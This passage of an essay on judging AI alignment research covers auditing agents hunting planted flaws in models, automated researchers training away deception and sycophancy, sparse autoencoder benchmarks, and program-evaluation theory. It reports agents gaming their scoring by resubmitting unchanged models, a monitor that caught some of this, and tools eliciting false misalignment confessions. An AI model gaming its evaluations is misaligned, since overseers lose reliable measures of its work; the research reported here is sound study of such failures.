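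Roger's prediction about individual models also has some support. In one model with a bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 15 of 16 using either of two other tools. The results give less support to his argument that researchers could judge most tools without an agent. Tools that produced good evidence when tested alone often failed to help the agent, which in one case ignored a tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a low score might reflect a poor investigator rather than a poor tool, in which case the evaluation would have missed progress.

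All 56 models have a planted flaw, so the success rates come only from positive controls. A run succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right, with no penalty for wrong guesses. False alarms are a real risk, because one tool, meant to make models more honest, often produced false confessions of misalignment. Running the same agents on models without a planted flaw would show how often they falsely report one.

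### Automated researchers working on known failures

Once a failure has trusted tests, AI agents can search for ways to fix it. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tried this on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to propose ways to train a small open model, train it for about 30 minutes per attempt, and receive a score.

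The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 50%, 50% and 4% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 22%, compared with an ordinary average of 35%. An agent therefore gained little by improving on one benchmark and neglecting another.

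The team checked each benchmark by reading about 25 questions and 25 model responses. It asked whether the official answers were correct, whether the responses showed the bad behavior rather than confusion about the task, and whether the benchmark differed from others for the same failure. It also required the untrained model to score between 5% and 90%, to leave room for improvement. These checks address some of the doubts about construct validity described earlier, but they are fairly light. Even if all 25 official answers are correct, up to about 11% of the full set could be wrong. Reading samples is also no substitute for a control, such as running a deception benchmark on one model known to be honest and another known to lie.

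A further experiment showed how easily optimizing for a single benchmark can produce illusory progress. One team of agents optimized for only one test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. Three teams that each optimized for one jailbreak benchmark had similar results, with an average change close to zero on the benchmarks they had not seen.

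### Whether the gains held up

The agents did much better when they had to satisfy several benchmarks. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. These hidden benchmarks closely resembled the visible ones by design. The hidden test for power seeking, for example, was a different set of games from the same benchmark.

Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model generates scenarios to provoke bad behavior in another, was a more independent test because the team had not used it to choose the methods. The chosen methods reduced bad behavior for almost every failure, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are good reason to believe that most of the improvement was real.

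The benchmark scores were less reliable for ranking methods. On deception, where a lower Petri score is better, the untrained model scored 7.5. The winning method scored 5.7 and one from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, a difference that chance could easily explain. A method near the bottom scored 8.1, worse than the untrained model, although its benchmark score was slightly positive. A funder could take a high benchmark score as a sign of progress here, but not a barely positive one.

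The methods may also have made the models worse at following instructions. To pass the team's check for lost abilities, a trained model only had to avoid scoring clearly below the original, and the check could miss a fall of 11 points or more. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five cases. Each fall could be chance, but if scores were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The loss looks real even though the ten results are not independent, since they share the same questions and some share a starting model.

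In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agents had optimized Petri scores directly in this trial, so the 65% is not an independent measure.

### The comparison with human researchers

The team also recruited 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on a relevant failure. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

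The humans never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents learned from about 150 scored attempts per failure. The agents also had more chances to be lucky, since there were only roughly four human ideas per failure. If all the methods were equally good, the best score out of 150 would beat the average by about 2.6 standard errors, compared with about 1 for the best out of four. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison.

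In its summary of the study, Anthropic highlights deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and six human proposals closed 20%. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Both methods had much the same central idea, training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. The results are good evidence that repeated testing finds effective methods with little effort, but they only weakly support the claim that the agents had better ideas.

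A monitor caught agents cheating on the scoring in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. To learn how much cheating the monitor missed, the team would need a positive control, such as a set of attempts with planted cheating.

### Failures nobody has characterized

These agents need a benchmark before they can start. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are too new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. They suggest training a system to predict the failures of the next generation of models from earlier ones, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a test.

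Fixing known failures could also make an unknown one worse. In one week-long run, agents worked on ten failures at once in a larger model. The model became more willing to help with harmful tasks in 135 of 340 submissions, mostly by amounts too small to distinguish from chance. The team noticed because this was one of the ten failures it was measuring.

Researchers could estimate this risk by hiding every test for one known failure, such as sycophancy, letting the agents work on the other nine, and then measuring the hidden one. Repeating this for each failure would show whether fixes tend to improve or worsen behavior that nobody was testing. The result would apply only to failures similar to those ten, because researchers can't use a failure as a control until they know about it.

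## A contested case: sparse autoencoders

Many interpretability researchers have spent the past few years working on sparse autoencoders, which they hope will show what concepts a language model is using. These tools scored well on the tests their developers relied on, then did badly in 2025 when researchers tried them on practical tasks. Other researchers have since found faults in both kinds of test, so the tools may have been somewhat overrated at first and somewhat underrated later.

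### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model represents every word or piece of a word as a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number is hard to interpret because it may be high for several unrelated subjects. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers. It stores each concept as a direction, a pattern across the whole list, and adds up the directions of the few concepts that are relevant at the moment.

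A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this addition. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, most of which are zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activations:

z = f(W_enc × x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec × z + b_dec

The network learns the weights W and b during training, and f sets weak features to zero. Each feature has its own direction in W_dec. An autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B might have 73,728 features, with about 160 active on any one word. The standard training objective is to minimize:

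loss = average of (‖x − x̂‖² + λ × ‖z‖₁)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how heavily training penalizes using many features. Some versions limit the number of active features directly. TopK, for example, keeps only the k strongest.

Researchers don't have to specify concepts in advance, so the autoencoder might find some that nobody had thought of. But the objective rewards compact reconstruction and doesn't measure whether the features match the concepts the model uses. Researchers label the features afterward, usually by asking another language model what the texts that activate a feature have in common.

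### What the agenda promised

Nanda wrote in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) that Google DeepMind's two main goals in interpretability were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the hopes behind this work. The most ambitious was that the features the autoencoders found would be the model's true concepts. A more modest hope was that the features would be accurate enough to be useful, for instance in detecting whether a model is only pretending to be aligned.

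Researchers also hoped to control models by turning features up or down, which they call steering. In a well-known demonstration, Anthropic researchers amplified one feature and got a model to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

Evidence that a sparse autoencoder is useful is weak evidence that it accurately describes the model, and vice versa. A rough set of features may still help someone find a bug, and an accurate set may be no more useful than existing tools.

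### High scores without the right features

Since nobody has a list of a model's true concepts, researchers have relied on indirect measures. A common one is explained variance, which is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activations and 1 if it is perfect.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this measure on artificial data with a known right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They trained four types of autoencoder on this data, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number to activate for each data point.

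When every true feature was equally common, three of the four types had an explained variance of about 0.67, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. Yet one of those three, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true features. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, which shows that they could be recovered. A feature counted as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the true one, where 1 means identical.

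In real models some concepts are much more common than others. When Korznikov and colleagues built this imbalance into the data, all four types had an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Researchers therefore couldn't have used explained variance to tell which design was better at recovering features.

The autoencoders found almost only the most common features. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, so an autoencoder can reconstruct most of the data while missing most of the concepts. This is a problem for alignment because the concepts that matter most, such as deceiving a user, may be rare.

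### Comparing autoencoders with random features

The same team trained autoencoders on real activations and, as a negative control, compared them with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. Besides explained variance, the team used three popular tests:

- Description accuracy: one language model describes a feature, and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it.
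- Single-feature probing: researchers pick the feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measure how well it classifies new ones.
- Editing: researchers use features to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and check that related facts stay the same.

The random versions scored almost as well as the fully trained ones on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing (0.73 against 0.72).

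But most of these figures come from a version whose directions were only partly random. They could move during training as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction that started at right angles to a real concept could end up with a cosine of 0.6 to it, which leaves plenty of room for learning.

When the decoder's directions were completely fixed, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and editing scores fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, so these tests can partly distinguish trained directions from random ones. Single-feature probing could not, since both versions scored 0.70 in one comparison. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on autoencoders.

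Description accuracy also fails to measure how often a feature misses texts that fit its label, because the label comes from texts that activate the feature. A feature labeled "harmful requests" might miss half of them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write new texts similar to those that activate each feature. Of 1,347 features with a description accuracy of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

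To check that the new texts were similar, the study mixed in known matches and texts written for unrelated features, and human judges classified nearly all of both correctly. The 82 are only 6% of the features, but the study had already excluded about four-fifths of its original sample, mostly because the features were too rare or stopped responding when the texts were shortened. The average feature also missed more of the new texts in larger autoencoders, which is a bad sign because the plan depended on making them larger.

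### Probing on 113 datasets

The practical tests of 2025 avoided the problem of unknown concepts by measuring whether autoencoders helped with a task people already wanted done. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on probing, in which a simple classifier uses a model's activations to predict something about the text. They thought features might help when training examples were scarce or badly labeled, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

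The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best of several ordinary classifiers, then recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the selection with autoencoder classifiers added to the candidates. If the autoencoder features were useful, adding these classifiers should have raised the test scores.

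With plenty of training data, an autoencoder classifier had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding autoencoders slightly lowered the average test score. That is about what we would expect if most of the 14 wins were luck. Adding autoencoders also did not help when there were very few examples or the classes were unbalanced. Ordinary logistic regression did better than the autoencoder classifiers when the team flipped some of the labels or changed the style or language of the test texts.

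Weak baselines nearly misled the team, who had wanted autoencoders to outperform the alternatives. Their blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, says they kept finding promising results for autoencoders that disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong alternative. Earlier papers that reported successes had compared autoencoders with alternatives of varying quality, so some of those successes may have been illusory for the same reason.

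### Steering and the AxBench results

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. For each layer tested, the paper took 500 concepts from the labels of existing autoencoder features. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction, and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that scored 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

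Asking the model to include the concept worked best. Autoencoders came last among the methods below, behind some that learned from 144 examples per concept. These included LoRA and LoReFT, which train a small set of extra weights, and ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction. Another method, difference in means, subtracts the average activations on text without the concept from the average on text with it. The table gives scores for Gemma 2 9B, together with two later results for autoencoders.

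| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, repeated test | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, repeated test, selected features | 0.546 | 0.470 |

### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

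Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including those disguised with new jailbreaks. They expected a classifier that used only a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activations, was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier using a single feature could not fit even the training data, and one using about 20 features fit it but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks.

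To look for the cause, the team trained its autoencoders further on chat data, since they had not learned from real conversations. This closed about half the gap. The team also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This probe did worse on the new jailbreaks than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder was apparently discarding information needed for the task.

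Smith and colleagues gave two possible explanations. The model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended. Or the concept might be there and the autoencoder might have failed to learn it. Either way, they took the result as evidence against autoencoders as a practical tool.

Autoencoders did help the team in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as ending in brackets, which a classifier could have exploited. But the team thought it could have found this difference without autoencoders given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues had used simpler methods to find problems of this kind.

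DeepMind's team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority and turned to other work, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models trained to deceive. It thought a major advance should have produced more clear successes by then. It did not base the decision on any single negative result, and it did not consider autoencoders useless.

The three negative results were not independent. All three teams relied mainly on Gemma Scope, DeepMind's collection of autoencoders, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on a Llama model with different autoencoders. Two of the DeepMind researchers also co-wrote the probing study. A flaw in Gemma Scope could have lowered the scores in all three studies.

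### Choosing better features for steering

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that AxBench had used the wrong features. Some features respond to a concept in the text but have little effect on what the model writes. When they strongly amplified a feature that responded to the word "primary", the model wrote "school" over and over. A feature in a later layer made the model mention hair in an otherwise normal sentence.

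To find features of the second kind, they gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience," and amplified one feature. They then checked how much more likely the model became to write the words most closely associated with it:

output score = P(with the feature amplified) − P(without)

P = (1 − rank ÷ vocabulary size) × probability

The rank and probability are those of the associated word that the model ranks highest. The score takes little computing and needs no examples of the concept. Features that responded strongly to a word in the text rarely had a high output score, so the usual practice of choosing features by the texts that activate them tends to pick poor ones for steering.

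On AxBench, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 gave scores roughly three times the originals (last row of the table), and the layer 31 score was higher than ReFT-r1's. But part of the gain did not come from selecting features. When Arad and colleagues repeated the test without selection, autoencoders already scored much higher than in the original, which accounts for about 30% of the improvement at layer 20 and 75% at layer 31. The researchers suggest that the difference came from using other instructions or from instability in the language model that did the rating. If so, the original AxBench scores are also less certain than they look.

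The selection also dropped a concept from the autoencoder's average if its feature had a low output score, while the other methods' averages still covered every concept. For someone who needs a particular concept, the scores without selection, 0.293 and 0.387, are more realistic, unless the autoencoder has another feature for the same concept.

Later work supports the view that the choice of features matters. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labeled features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts and set the steering strength separately for each feature. Their autoencoders scored close to LoRA on AxBench's scale but below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also used output scores and kept only the 50 best matches, so they too tested autoencoders on favorable concepts. Their method needs labeled data, so it loses one of the main attractions of autoencoders. *Enhancing SAE-based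 Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer.

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that comparing steering with prompting may be unfair, since developers train models to follow instructions. The comparison is fair for a user who wants a poem about baseball. But researchers became interested in steering partly because users can get around instructions with jailbreaks, and AxBench did not test whether steering still works when a user tries to defeat it.

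### The 2026 audit of autoencoder benchmarks

By 2026, researchers mostly compared autoencoders using SAEBench, a standard set of tests. In May, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of these tests in three ways.

He first ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. If a score's standard deviation over the five runs is s, the scores of two autoencoders tested once each must differ by more than about 3.9 × s to be significantly different at the 5% level. For probing with one feature, this threshold was 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues' trained and random autoencoders differed by 0.03, so the near match may partly reflect noise in the test.

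Chanin then trained four similar variants of one autoencoder design, each from three random seeds, and followed their scores during training. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the others, each seed produced a different winner, so a researcher who ran the comparison once would have picked a winner more or less at random.

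Finally, he used artificial data with 16,384 known features to check whether better autoencoders got better scores. He included a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, as a positive control.

| Test | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets | The most reliable test, but it had trouble separating similar designs |
| Probing on 5 datasets | An artificial version tracked the true features but gave nearly all autoencoders top marks on easy tasks |
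| Editing facts | The main score had little noise; there was no way to check it against known features |
| Description accuracy | Fairly low noise, but it could not separate similar designs; there was no way to check it against known features |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation | Scores often fell during training and had almost no relation to the true features at the default setting |
| Spurious Correlation Removal | The perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones |

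Both tests that failed involve deleting features. In Spurious Correlation Removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data in which, for example, all the doctors are men. They then delete the features most closely related to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. When they deleted 500 features instead of the default 10, better autoencoders tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.64). In Targeted Probe Perturbation, researchers delete the features for one category and check that classifiers for other categories still work. Chanin advises against using either test.

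The most reliable test uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, so the audit gives no reason to dismiss their negative result as noise. But it suggests that researchers who used the other tests to improve autoencoders may have adopted some useless changes and rejected some good ones. Most of the audit used a single language model, and a test that passed could still have faults that only show up on real concepts.

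### Whether autoencoders find the same features twice

If features are a model's true concepts, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same ones. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that changing the random seed often leaves fewer than half of the features the same. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. On the artificial data, autoencoders also recovered mostly the common features.

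Sparse autoencoders learn more stable features when trained on more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on between 5 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the larger run. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the share of such features rose from 2.2% with 5 million tokens to 16.9% with 25 million and 28.9% with 50 million. Reconstruction and several other scores were already close to those of the full run, so someone relying on them alone would have stopped training long before the features settled.

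Even 28.9% may overestimate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three pairs of matching features that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both features have the same index number, out of many thousands. That would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random values.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a more hopeful interpretation. Individual features may change from run to run while groups of them cover the same part of the model's activity, much as two people can describe the same positions in a field, one using north and east and the other using northeast and northwest. If this is right, the autoencoder has found something real about the model, but a researcher shouldn't treat any one unstable feature as a concept the model uses.

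### Which failure each finding supports

Evaluation failed to the extent that researchers took high scores on indirect tests as proof that autoencoders had found a model's concepts. The reconstructions may have been as good as reported, but good reconstruction was not evidence for that claim. This judgment would change if autoencoders with higher scores also recovered known features better, including rare ones, in many kinds of realistic artificial data. Fully trained autoencoders would also have to beat completely random ones by a wide margin over several seeds.

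Recovering only 3 of 3,200 features looks like an implementation failure, because TopK found nearly all of them in the same data. The failure to find rare features is more serious, because it affected all four types. It points to a theory failure, since the training objective does little to reward an autoencoder for representing rare features. Researchers could test this by training on much more data. If the rare features then appeared, the objective would be sound and the earlier training would have been inadequate.

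Unstable features are also evidence of a theory failure, but only in the claim that there is one true list of concepts for an autoencoder to find. Training several large autoencoders from different seeds on steadily increasing amounts of data would settle the question. If agreement between their features kept rising toward 100%, the instability would be due to too little training. If it leveled off well below that, researchers would have to give up the idea of a single list or find a different objective.

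The usefulness study covered 113 datasets and used strong baselines, so its negative result is evidence that the theory was wrong about one specific claim, that features make better classifiers in difficult conditions. But an ordinary linear probe can already use any direction in the activations, so even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten it. Researchers could settle this with a positive control, by running the same comparison on artificial data and giving one classifier the true features. The negative result would stand if that classifier beat the ordinary probe when examples were scarce, while a tie would mean the comparison could not have detected a successful autoencoder.

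DeepMind's result was partly an implementation failure, since additional training on conversations closed about half the gap. The remaining half could come from the theory or the implementation. If training with more conversations and more features kept shrinking the gap, that would suggest the implementation was at fault.

Whether the steering result counts as an evaluation failure depends on the conclusion drawn from it, as with the payments to released prisoners. AxBench correctly found that prompting works better, and none of the replies has overturned that. But it was an evaluation failure to conclude from AxBench that autoencoder features can't steer a model, because better-chosen features do. A fairer test would fix the list of concepts in advance, count a concept as a failure if a method has no feature for it, and use the same instructions and rater for every method. It should also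 include users who try to talk the model out of the behavior, since steering might beat prompting there.

None of these contests measured how well autoencoders help people discover problems they weren't looking for, the use DeepMind's team still found most promising. Researchers could test this by giving investigators models with planted flaws, as in the auditing experiments described earlier, and letting half use autoencoders and the rest use the best alternatives. If the autoencoder group found more flaws in the same time, the tool would be useful for auditing, even if its features were not the model's true concepts.

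## When blaming the evaluation is an excuse

Some defenders of sparse autoencoders named a particular fault in a test and showed that scores rose once they fixed it. But a team with a disappointing result can also call the evaluation unfair without saying what a fair one would have found. In the 1980s, Peter Rossi thought some of his fellow evaluators were doing this to defend social programs in general.

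### Rossi's answer to the critics

In the two decades before Rossi's 1987 paper, most rigorous assessments found that programs had little or no effect, and some evaluators blamed the quantitative methods. In the paper, Rossi called these critics "revisionists" and named Michael Patton and Egon Guba, who both argued for qualitative methods.

He accepted some of the criticism, agreeing that quantitative studies could be inflexible and coped badly with programs that kept changing. But he suspected that the critics had reasoned backward, deciding that the methods must be wrong because they found it hard to believe that so many programs had failed.

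Rossi thought the qualitative alternatives were worse. Qualitative evaluators also have to show that the program caused the change and that the finding would hold elsewhere, and he complained that they ordinarily didn't try. Many of them seemed to assume, as program staff do, that any effort to improve social conditions must have some effect, which the evaluator has to find. On that assumption, no result could count against a program. Rossi therefore accepted the findings of zero effect as real and looked for the fault in the programs.

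That last step doesn't follow, because Rossi had shown only that the critics had nothing better to offer. A bathroom scale can be wrong even if the only alternative is guessing. Rossi's Stainless Steel Law, that better-designed assessments are more likely to find no effect, was a stronger argument.

### What happens when the design improves

If crude methods had been hiding the effects of good programs, better methods should have revealed larger effects, but Rossi's impression was that they showed smaller ones. In *Does Research Design Affect Study Outcomes in Criminal Justice?* (2001), David Weisburd and colleagues later found that criminal justice studies with weaker designs were more likely to favor the treatment and less likely to report that it did harm. The difference remained even between randomized studies and the best of the non-randomized ones. Welsh, Peel and colleagues (2011)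 describe the relationship as moderate, so a funder shouldn't expect it to hold in every case. It probably didn't hold for Head Start.

Small samples are a weak excuse for a whole field's disappointing results. They can explain why many trials find no significant effect, but not why the average estimate is zero, because they make estimates scatter more widely without pulling the average toward zero. Suppose that programs really raise scores by 5 points and that 100 unbiased trials each have a standard error of 5 points. Only about 17 of the trials would find a significant gain, but the average of all 100 estimates would be close to 5, with a standard error of 0.5.

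In *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered*, Rossi (2003) admitted that he had never collected data for his laws. He had read many evaluations and formed a strong impression. He may have been mostly recalling which ones reported a significant effect, rather than the average effect across them. If so, low power could account for more of the pattern than the wording of the Iron Law suggests.

The best-designed trials also tend to be bigger, which can weaken the program itself. An opinion piece in Education Week (2009) points out that researchers who once tested a teaching method on 30 or 40 students per group now need 30 classes or 20 schools. Graduate students can no longer supervise every classroom each day, so some of the drop in effects may come from worse implementation. Worse implementation doesn't support the claim that the evaluation missed the effect, because the effect in an ordinary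 classroom really is smaller.

Most of this evidence is about removing one fault, which is that weak designs tend to credit a program with improvements that would have happened anyway. It has little bearing on a test that does not measure the benefit at all, as in the invented agenda. But the most common fault in evaluations of social programs exaggerates success, so someone who blames the evaluation should at least be able to name a fault that hides it.

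### The best replies to Rossi

The charge that the critics ignored validity was too harsh on Guba. In *Criteria for Assessing the Trustworthiness of Naturalistic Inquiries* (1981), he had proposed counterparts to validity, reliability and objectivity for studies in natural settings, though he called the attempt "primitive". He also argued that tight control has a drawback, because a laboratory result may apply only in another laboratory.

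Guba's approach has two drawbacks for a funder. He assumed that general truths about social behavior are out of reach and that an evaluator can hope only for "working hypotheses" about one setting. A funder who wants to know whether a training method will work on next year's models needs more than that. Guba also wanted the design to develop during the study. This lets an evaluator follow up unexpected findings, but it also lets a sympathetic evaluator keep looking until something good turns up.

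Patton (2008) had a better answer for programs that keep changing. In *Evaluation Focus Options*, he recalls a five-year contract with a community leadership program. He was to spend half the time helping to improve it and half judging whether it worked. At the midpoint he told the staff to stop making changes, but they refused because they had learned that each new group needed something different. He later developed what he calls developmental evaluation, in which the evaluator joins the team and supplies data as the program changes.

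Developmental evaluation suits a research team that is still exploring, but Patton is clear that it gives no overall judgment of effectiveness, so a team can't cite it as evidence that its agenda works. He also reprints a comic verse about a man who fires a rifle at a curtain and then draws the bull's-eye around the hole.

Patton also describes an idea from the philosopher and evaluator Michael Scriven that makes it harder for a team to change its goals to fit its results. The evaluator avoids learning the program's goals, records whatever effects it has, and judges them by what the participants need. An outside reviewer could do this for an alignment agenda by examining a team's results without reading its proposal. Marvin Alkin, another evaluator, objected that the evaluator's own goals then replace the program's. A funder could limit this problem by listing the needs that matter before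 the reviewer starts.

In later work, Scriven (2008) rejected the view that randomized trials are the foundation of causal knowledge, since people identified causes long before science existed. He is right that nobody needs a trial to detect a large, immediate effect, such as a model refusing every request after a botched training run. But no one could have noticed an 8 percent fall in re-arrests just by watching released prisoners.

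By 2003 Rossi had partly come to agree with his critics. He said that the Iron and Stainless Steel Laws could not be taken seriously as he had first stated them. *Program Evaluation's Path to Greater Policy Relevance* (*Evaluation Review*, 2024) describes them as a humorous overstatement. Rossi by then knew of many well-conducted assessments that had found worthwhile effects. He also believed that small organizations without enough money or skill carried out most evaluations, and that their findings were not credible. He concluded that in many areas nobody knew whether the programs were worth anything.

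This is a good reason to distrust a negative verdict from a weak evaluation, but a defender can't use it as evidence that the program worked. Brown (2020), in *The Evolving Art of Program Evaluation*, suggests looking instead at the theory of how the program works, the pattern across all the estimates, and records of how staff delivered it. One of his examples is a program meant to keep people out of the hospital by giving them more primary care. If hospital stays fall by a sizable but non-significant amount and total costs fall significantly, the program may well have worked. If all the savings come from fewer office visits, the comparison group was probably poor, because the program was supposed to increase those visits.

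### Repairs that predict something new

The philosopher Imre Lakatos dealt with a more general version of this problem in a 1970 essay on scientific research programs. He observed that scientists seldom drop a central theory because one prediction fails. They change some other assumption, such as how an instrument works, and Lakatos thought they were often right to do so. He called a research program progressive if these changes predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they only account for failures that have already happened.

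Astronomy has an example of each outcome. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed a second unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. This was also a fair prediction, but astronomers searched for decades and didn't find the planet. Anyone who then said that Vulcan was too small to see would have been protecting Newton's theory without making a new prediction that could fail. This time the theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit in 1915.

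"The test missed our progress" is the same sort of repair. The claim that an early steering test had used the wrong autoencoder features was useful because it implied that other features would steer better, and they did. Rossi's account of the payments to released prisoners, which Hans Zeisel disputed, also led to a new prediction, that payments should reduce re-arrests if they were not conditional on unemployment. But a statistical model of the old data could not test that prediction.

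Lakatos set no time limit for abandoning a degenerating research program. He allowed that such a program might recover, and thought scientists could reasonably stay with it if they were honest about its record. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that, without a time limit, nobody ever has to give up. But Lakatos thought journals could reject a degenerating program's papers and foundations could refuse to fund it. A funder can set a limit by agreeing in advance how many repaired evaluations it will pay for.

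Evaluators should be equally open to criticism of their tests, because an evaluator who dismisses every complaint about a test is as dogmatic as a team that never accepts a bad result. Campbell (1991), in *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, imagined a society that would not dogmatically defend its goals or its methods against disconfirming evidence.

### A procedure for testing the excuse

When a team blames the evaluation, the funder can take the complaint through six steps, shown here for the invented agenda.

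1. Name the fault. "The benchmark is unfair" is too vague. The team should say that the test counts a wrong answer as wrong even if it carries a warning.
2. Say which way the fault biases the result. Ignoring the warnings can hide a benefit but can't create one. If the test questions had leaked into the training data, the true result would probably be worse than the reported one, so the leak would be no excuse.
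3. Predict what a repaired evaluation would show. The team expects that about one in nine answers without a warning will be wrong, compared with two in five before the training.
4. Fix the criterion beforehand. The funder will accept the excuse if fewer than 20% of unwarned answers are wrong and no more than 5% of right answers carry a warning. The second condition stops the team from passing by attaching warnings to nearly everything.
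5. Run the repaired evaluation on 1,000 new questions. About 700 answers should have no warning, which gives a margin of error of about 2.4 points, enough to tell 11% from 20%. If the figure comes out at 35%, the excuse has failed.
6. Apply equal scrutiny to favorable results. If the score had fallen to 190 wrong answers, the funder should have been just as ready to look for leaked questions.

A dispute over restorative justice shows why the fourth step matters. In these programs, offenders typically meet their victims to discuss the crime. Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts’ Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, describe seven British trials that they set up and Joanna Shapland independently evaluated. When Sherman saw a draft of her report, he objected that it measured whether offenders were reconvicted but not how often. The fault was specific and could hide a benefit,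 since an offender with one new conviction instead of four would still count as a failure.

Shapland added the analysis, and it showed 27% fewer reconvictions across the seven trials. None of the trials was significant alone, but all seven favored the program. If the meetings made no difference, all seven would favor the program about once in 128 times.

The result is encouraging, but Sherman had helped develop the program and asked for the new measure after seeing the draft. If that measure hadn't helped, he could have suggested another. The 27% would be more convincing if everyone had agreed on the measure before the trials began. In four earlier Australian trials, which Sherman and Strang evaluated themselves, the average effect was zero.

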